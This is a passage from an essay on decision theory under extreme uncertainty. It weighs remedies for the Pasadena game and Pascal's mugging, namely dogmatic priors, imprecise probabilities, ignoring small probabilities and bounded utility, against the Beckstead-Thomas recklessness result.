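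We could also try to compare options that have no expected utility. If both dinners lead to the Pasadena game in exactly the same cases, the game cancels when we subtract one dinner's utilities from the other's. If one dinner is even slightly more likely to lead to it, a small multiple of the game is left over and the difference has no value. Bartha (2016), in *Making Do Without Expectations*, uses relative utilities to compare such gambles. As Hájek and Jackson explain, Bartha's basic quantity is a ratio of differences,

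(U(A) − U(Z)) / (U(B) − U(Z)),

where A and B are the options being compared and Z is a third option that serves as a base point.

### The defence of a dogmatic prior

If none of these repairs works, the agent can still set q to zero. Critics call such a prior *dogmatic* because the evidence doesn't justify its certainty, while its defenders reply that evidence can't justify any prior.

Suppose a coin lands heads 99 times in a row. An agent that began by giving every sequence of 100 tosses the same probability still gives the next toss an even chance of being heads. To learn anything about the next toss from the first 99, it has to favour some sequences before seeing any tosses. Most people favour the simpler ones, a policy known as Occam's razor. Justifying this policy by its past success is circular, because it assumes that the future will resemble the past.

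Perhaps we accept Occam's razor because we couldn't learn or make decisions without it. A prior that leaves every option without an expected utility is also useless for making decisions. By the same reasoning, an agent may start from a prior that excludes the hypotheses that cause this problem.

Leonard Savage's account of probability makes the certainty seem less extreme. On this account, an agent's probabilities describe its choices. Considering A more probable than B means preferring to receive a prize if A happens rather than the same prize if B happens. An agent that gives the Pasadena game probability zero then refuses to let the game affect any of its choices, but it need not claim to know that the game will never happen.

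#### From preferences to beliefs

The obvious objection to excluding hypotheses for the sake of choice is that it is motivated reasoning. Suppose two astronomers have the same evidence. One values every happy life equally, without limit, while the other cares only about her own comfort, which can't exceed a certain level. Only the first has to exclude hypotheses about enormous hidden populations, so the two now disagree about what the universe contains despite sharing the same evidence. If the first astronomer changed her ethical views, she would have a reason to change her cosmology too.

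A defender could avoid this by choosing a prior that doesn't depend on the agent's values. As we saw, one steep prior gives convergent sums for every computable utility function, and for the machine with buttons, a strict limit on computing time works for every utility function, computable or not. Both astronomers could adopt such a prior. Their reason would still be that it makes choice easier, but their different values would no longer lead them to disagree about the facts.

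The usefulness argument also supports less than some of its defenders want, because it justifies only the exclusions needed for expected utilities to converge. Without those exclusions, no option has an expected utility and the agent can't choose. But an agent that concludes it should give its wallet to Pascal's mugger can choose, even if people dislike the choice. An agent that makes only the exclusions the argument justifies may therefore still have to pay the mugger.

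#### Arbitrary exclusions

An agent might exclude hypotheses that involve extra dimensions or large coincidences, or that need long programs. It is hard to see a reason to prefer one of these exclusions to another, and moving a cutoff by a single hypothesis can change which option has the highest expected utility.

Occam's razor is also partly arbitrary, since what counts as simple depends on the language, but this does less harm than excluding hypotheses. Two agents who exclude different hypotheses may disagree forever. If they instead measure simplicity in different programming languages, both can still give every computable hypothesis a positive probability. Neither then excludes what the other allows, so by Blackwell and Dubins's theorem each is certain that shared evidence will bring them to agree.

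Usefulness doesn't uniquely support Occam's razor either. An agent could have a prior that favours simple hypotheses but gives probability 0.9 to the claim that gravity will stop on 1 January 2100. The agent could still learn about most things and make decisions, so an argument from usefulness alone would permit this prior. The defender can reply that nobody has a better justification for Occam's razor. But in that case, usefulness gives no reason to consider a dogmatic prior more reasonable than the one about gravity.

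#### Physical theories with infinite value

Nick Beckstead pointed out that, according to some current theories in physics, people could eventually produce infinitely many happy lives. If utility is proportional to the number of happy lives, an agent that gives such a theory any positive probability may have an infinite term in its expected utilities. To rule this out, the agent has to give the theory zero probability.

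This is much harder to accept than excluding a rule that prints 9^9^9^9 on every untested button. Physicists take these theories seriously, and observations could support them over their rivals. An agent that excludes them can never learn from those observations.

The agent might keep the theory and exclude only the claim that its own choices affect whether infinitely many lives come about. It would then be certain about its own influence instead of about physics. This exclusion is smaller, but the evidence still doesn't support it.

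Alternatively, the agent could choose the option with the highest probability of an infinite payoff, and use ordinary expected utility only when no option has any chance of one. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Hájek for 80,000 Hours, pointed out that if every action has some chance of an infinite payoff, the agent never gets to use ordinary expected utility.

### Hypotheses with nothing in their favour

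Some exclusions might not need a practical argument. The commenter on the 2011 example wanted to exclude hypotheses whose only support is that no observation has ruled them out, such as the hypothesis that the laws of physics hold except on October 21, 2011. This policy takes no account of utility, so it is not motivated reasoning. It excludes a hypothesis on which one coin turns green that day as readily as one on which 3↑↑↑3 people suffer.

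The data can't settle which hypotheses have something in their favour, because Constant, Double and the rule that prints 9^9^9^9 on every untested button all predicted with certainty that button 1 would print 2. If Constant has more support than the others, that is because the agent found it more plausible to begin with. The policy is therefore a rule about priors that gives a hypothesis positive probability only if it has some initial plausibility.

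Because the policy ignores utility, it may not restore convergence. It will restore convergence if only finitely many deterministic hypotheses have anything in their favour, since a finite class always has a largest utility. But the physical theories that allow infinitely many happy lives do have something in their favour, so the agent would have to keep them.

Hypotheses can also become plausible later. In 1800 nobody had any reason to believe that moving clocks run slow. An agent that gave this hypothesis zero probability at the time, and always followed Bayes' rule, could never have come to accept it. People in this position usually add the new hypothesis to their list. In his interview, Hájek mentioned a statistician's similar advice to leave the strangest scenarios out of the model. This is easier to defend than a permanent zero, because we expect to revise our models.

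### An imprecise probability

Hájek and Smithson themselves propose giving the Pasadena game no exact probability. To use Hájek and Jackson's example, most people couldn't say exactly how probable it is that their neighbour has a can of tuna in the pantry, or even whether the probability is above 0.5. An *imprecise probability* represents this state of mind with a set of probability functions, or more simply with the interval their values cover.

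Hájek and Smithson propose assigning the Pasadena game an interval of probabilities from zero to some positive number. The positive upper end makes the agent open-minded, and the zero at the lower end allows it to choose. Suppose the interval is 0 to 0.01. If the game has probability 0, Chinese food and pizza have ordinary expected utilities. At any positive probability in the interval, neither dinner has an expected utility. The agent could therefore follow the one probability that ranks the two dinners, since none of the others ranks them differently.

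Someone who accepts regularity can object to setting the interval's lower end at zero. Hájek and Jackson report that Rinard replied to an earlier use of this idea against Pascal's Wager by arguing that if it is irrational to give a contingent claim a probability of zero, it may be just as irrational to give it an interval that includes zero. The interval could start from an infinitesimal instead, but an infinitesimal probability of playing the Pasadena game is still positive, so the original problem returns.

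The agent also has trouble learning, since no amount of evidence makes it confident that the game is genuine. Suppose it sees evidence that is 1,000 times as probable if the game is genuine as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the upper end of its probability interval rises from 0.01 to about 0.91, but the lower end stays at 0. After a second piece of evidence of the same strength, the interval runs from 0 to 0.9999.

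In *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga objects to imprecise probabilities in general. In his example, an agent knows in advance that someone will offer it two bets on a claim H, one immediately after the other. The first bet loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if H is false. The second wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if H is false. Taking both bets earns $5 whatever happens, so it would be irrational to refuse both.

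If the probability of H ranges from 0 to 0.91, the first bet has an expected value between −$7.75 and $15, and the second between −$10 and $12.75. An agent that may refuse any bet with a negative expected value for some probability in that range may refuse both. Elga argues that there is no acceptable account of how imprecise probabilities should guide choice.

The agent could avoid this result by always using the lower end of the interval. It would then take the first bet and refuse the second, just like someone who was certain that H is false, so not ruling out H would make no difference to what it did.

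Imprecise probabilities may also leave the agent without guidance on important questions. *Should you go with your best guess?* defends indeterminate beliefs but accepts that they could have far-reaching consequences. If our estimates of how our actions affect the distant future ought to be highly indeterminate, we may have no reason to consider most interventions good, bad or neutral in expectation.

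### Rounding down

Another approach is to keep the small probability as a belief but ignore it when choosing. Nicholas Smith proposed a rule of this kind in 2014 as a solution to the Pasadena game. As Hájek and Jackson explain, Smith holds that any lottery in any decision problem has some positive probability threshold, and a fully rational agent need not consider outcomes below it. Bradley Monton has also argued that we may ignore some very small probabilities. Hájek discussed Smith's solution critically in *Unexpected Expectations* (2014).

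A major advantage of rounding down over exclusion is that the agent can still learn. Evidence can raise a hypothesis's small positive probability above the threshold, and the agent then takes the hypothesis into account.

*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* argues that maximising expected utility makes sense for a single bet because, over a lifetime of similar bets, the results will probably average out. But suppose that every second for 60 years, someone offers you a bet with a 10^-21 chance of paying off. That is about 1.9 billion bets, and the chance that even one of them pays off is about 2 in a trillion. The paper therefore proposes ignoring a probability if you would expect fewer than one success from all the bets of that kind in your lifetime. The author concedes that this threshold is probably too high, because it would mean not wearing a seat belt.

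#### How to divide the outcomes

Readers of the proposal pointed out that the agent's choice can depend on how it describes the outcomes. Suppose an unhealthy diet adds a one-in-a-million risk of each of a million diseases. If the agent considers the diseases one at a time, it ignores every risk. But if the risks are independent, the probability of getting at least one disease is about 63%, which the agent would not ignore if it considered them together.

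Dividing the outcomes more finely can leave the agent with nothing to consider. Every sequence of 40 coin tosses has a probability of less than one in a trillion, so an agent that ignores anything below that level must ignore every possible result. Smith's rule allows a lower threshold for this lottery, but no positive threshold is low enough for a dart that may land at any exact point.

The threshold also causes problems. One reader imagined a person who lives for 80 years. Under the threshold, if a terrible event happens every 80.01 years, the person should ignore it, but if it happens every 79.99 years, preventing it should be the main aim of their life. The same reader described an "inverse lottery" with 10,000 tickets, in which one randomly chosen ticket holder must pay $20,000 and each of the others gets $1. If everyone ignores a probability of 1 in 10,000, people will take all the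 tickets, and the organiser will make $10,001.

The agent may also be able to choose which outcomes to ignore. Sprenger and Heesen raise this objection against the use of weak expectations, which guide choice only if we may neglect outcomes with a small total probability. In a single Pasadena game, the losses from toss 20 onwards have a total probability of about 1.3 in a million. The game has infinite expected utility if we ignore only these losses, but minus infinity if we ignore only the gains from toss 21 onwards, which are even less probable.

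Ignoring every outcome whose probability is below the same threshold avoids this problem. With a threshold of one in a million, the game ends after 19 tosses and is worth about 0.72. But it doesn't make every comparison stable, because in other cases the preferred option changes each time the threshold passes another outcome's probability.

#### A certain loss

Hájek and Jackson list Isaacs and Cibinel among the critics of Smith's rule and report Kosonen's argument that ignoring small probabilities exposes an agent to money pumps, which are series of trades that each look attractive to the agent but together guarantee a loss.

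For example, suppose an agent ignores outcomes with a probability below one in a million. It owns a ticket that pays 10,000,000 units if event E happens and 10,000,001 if event F happens. E and F can't both happen, and each has a probability of 0.75 in a million. The agent ignores both prizes, so it sells the ticket for a penny.

The buyer then offers another ticket, which pays 10,000,000 if either E or F happens. This prize has a probability of 1.5 in a million, so the agent takes it into account, values the ticket at 15 units and pays 10 for it. It has now exchanged its original ticket for one that never pays more, and is almost 10 units poorer. Looking ahead doesn't prevent this, because the agent thinks its final position is better than its starting one.

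The agent could fix this by ranking all the outcomes from worst to best and ignoring a small total probability at each end. The two tickets would then have almost the same value. But like an agent that excludes hypotheses, it would still be indifferent between options that differ only in the outcomes it ignores.

Ignoring small probabilities may also be the wrong explanation of why people refuse to pay the mugger. Hájek and Jackson describe Kaczmarek's example of a warlord who has a medicine that could save millions. She will release the medicine if you give her your wallet and it snows in Los Angeles next week. Snow there is extremely unlikely, yet handing over the wallet seems more reasonable than paying the mugger. Some philosophers therefore propose ignoring far-fetched possibilities instead, but nobody has found a rule for identifying them that doesn't create new problems.

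### A bounded utility function

If utility has a maximum and a minimum, every expected utility converges under every prior. The agent can then give positive probability to the Pasadena hypothesis, the theories with infinitely many happy lives, and every computable rule for the machine.

Sprenger and Heesen think bounded utility is also more realistic. They cite Aumann's observation that no rational person would exchange a long and happy life for a gamble with a one in 10^100 chance of something even better, if they would otherwise lose everything they value. If utility is unbounded, some prize would be good enough to make that exchange worthwhile.

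Their main result concerns people who value money differently, but whose utility always increases continuously with money and never exceeds some limit. These people may disagree about the price of a single Pasadena game played for dollars. But if they instead receive the average payoff from many games, the prices they would pay all approach ln 2 dollars as the number of games grows.

Hájek gave several objections to bounded utility in his interview with 80,000 Hours. He argued that length, volume and time have no upper limit, so it isn't clear why utility should have one. One of his students joked that he hated his home town so much that his utility was equal to his distance from it. Hájek also argued that when a quantity does have a limit, we can usually explain it and say where it is, as with angles or probabilities.

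The objection is stronger when utility measures how good the world is for everyone. Suppose the value of N happy lives is K × N/(N + K), where K is a trillion. This is close to N when N is small, but it never exceeds a trillion. If 10^15 happy people live on distant planets, one more happy life on Earth is worth about a millionth of what it would be worth if those planets were empty. It seems wrong that the value of helping someone should depend on how many people live on distant planets.

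An agent near the bottom of its utility scale will also take reckless risks. Suppose utility can't fall below −1,000,000, and a disaster worth −999,999 will happen if a coin lands tails. Someone offers to add 2 units if the coin lands heads, in exchange for making the disaster as bad as they like if it lands tails. The agent accepts, because it gains 2 units on heads and can't lose more than 1 on tails.

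An agent that adopts a bounded utility function because an unbounded one makes choice difficult is open to the same suspicion as an agent with a dogmatic prior, because it changes its values to avoid an awkward result, much as the other agent changes its beliefs. Changing values may be easier to excuse, since beliefs should answer to the evidence and it is less clear that values should. But if every happy life matters equally, the bounded function is also a mistake. And someone whose values remain unbounded still has no advice about how to choose.

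### Recklessness and timidity

A result by Beckstead and Thomas challenges each of these remedies. As Hájek and Jackson report it, we must accept *fanaticism*, be extraordinarily averse to risk, or have intransitive preferences. Fanaticism, also called recklessness, is the view that for any finite good and any positive probability, however small, some greater finite good would be better to have with that probability than the first good for certain.

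The argument for this result can use a long series of gambles. The first option saves 1,000 lives for certain. Each later option has a 1% lower probability of success than the one before, but would save a million times as many people if it succeeded. Refusing such a small reduction in probability for such an enormous gain would be extremely timid. But after 1,375 steps, the probability of success is below one in a million. If each option is better than the one before and preferences are transitive, this last gamble is better than saving 1,000 people for certain. A longer series extends this conclusion to probabilities arbitrarily close to zero.

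An agent that maximises expected utility with an unbounded utility function accepts every step if the gains are large enough, and is therefore reckless. With a bounded utility function, the agent refuses at some point, because its utility is already close to the maximum and more lives add too little. An agent that rounds small probabilities down to zero refuses any step that takes the probability below its threshold, however many more lives it might save. Imprecise probabilities don't help, because the probabilities in this series are known exactly.

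Hájek and Jackson mention Wilkinson, who defends fanaticism on the grounds that rejecting it has even less acceptable consequences, and Russell, who thinks the situation is unstable because there are plausible principles on both sides.

A prior that excludes or penalises large utilities seems to avoid the problem. If a stranger offers to save a million times as many people, the agent might think the claim a million times less probable, instead of 1% less probable. It would then never meet the series of gambles in practice. It could still accept a long shot when it had good evidence for the probability. For example, in a close election with N voters, one vote might have about a 1/N chance of changing the result, with an effect proportional to N. Voting could then be worthwhile even though paying the mugger would not be.

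But Beckstead and Thomas's result is about how to rank gambles whose probabilities are given. A prior affects how probable the agent thinks it is that the stranger can save so many people. Once the agent is certain that a gamble has a one-in-a-million chance of success, its prior has no further effect on the choice, and if its utility function is unbounded, it will take the gamble for a large enough prize. It can avoid this only by refusing to believe, whatever the evidence, that anyone could offer such a large prize with that probability.
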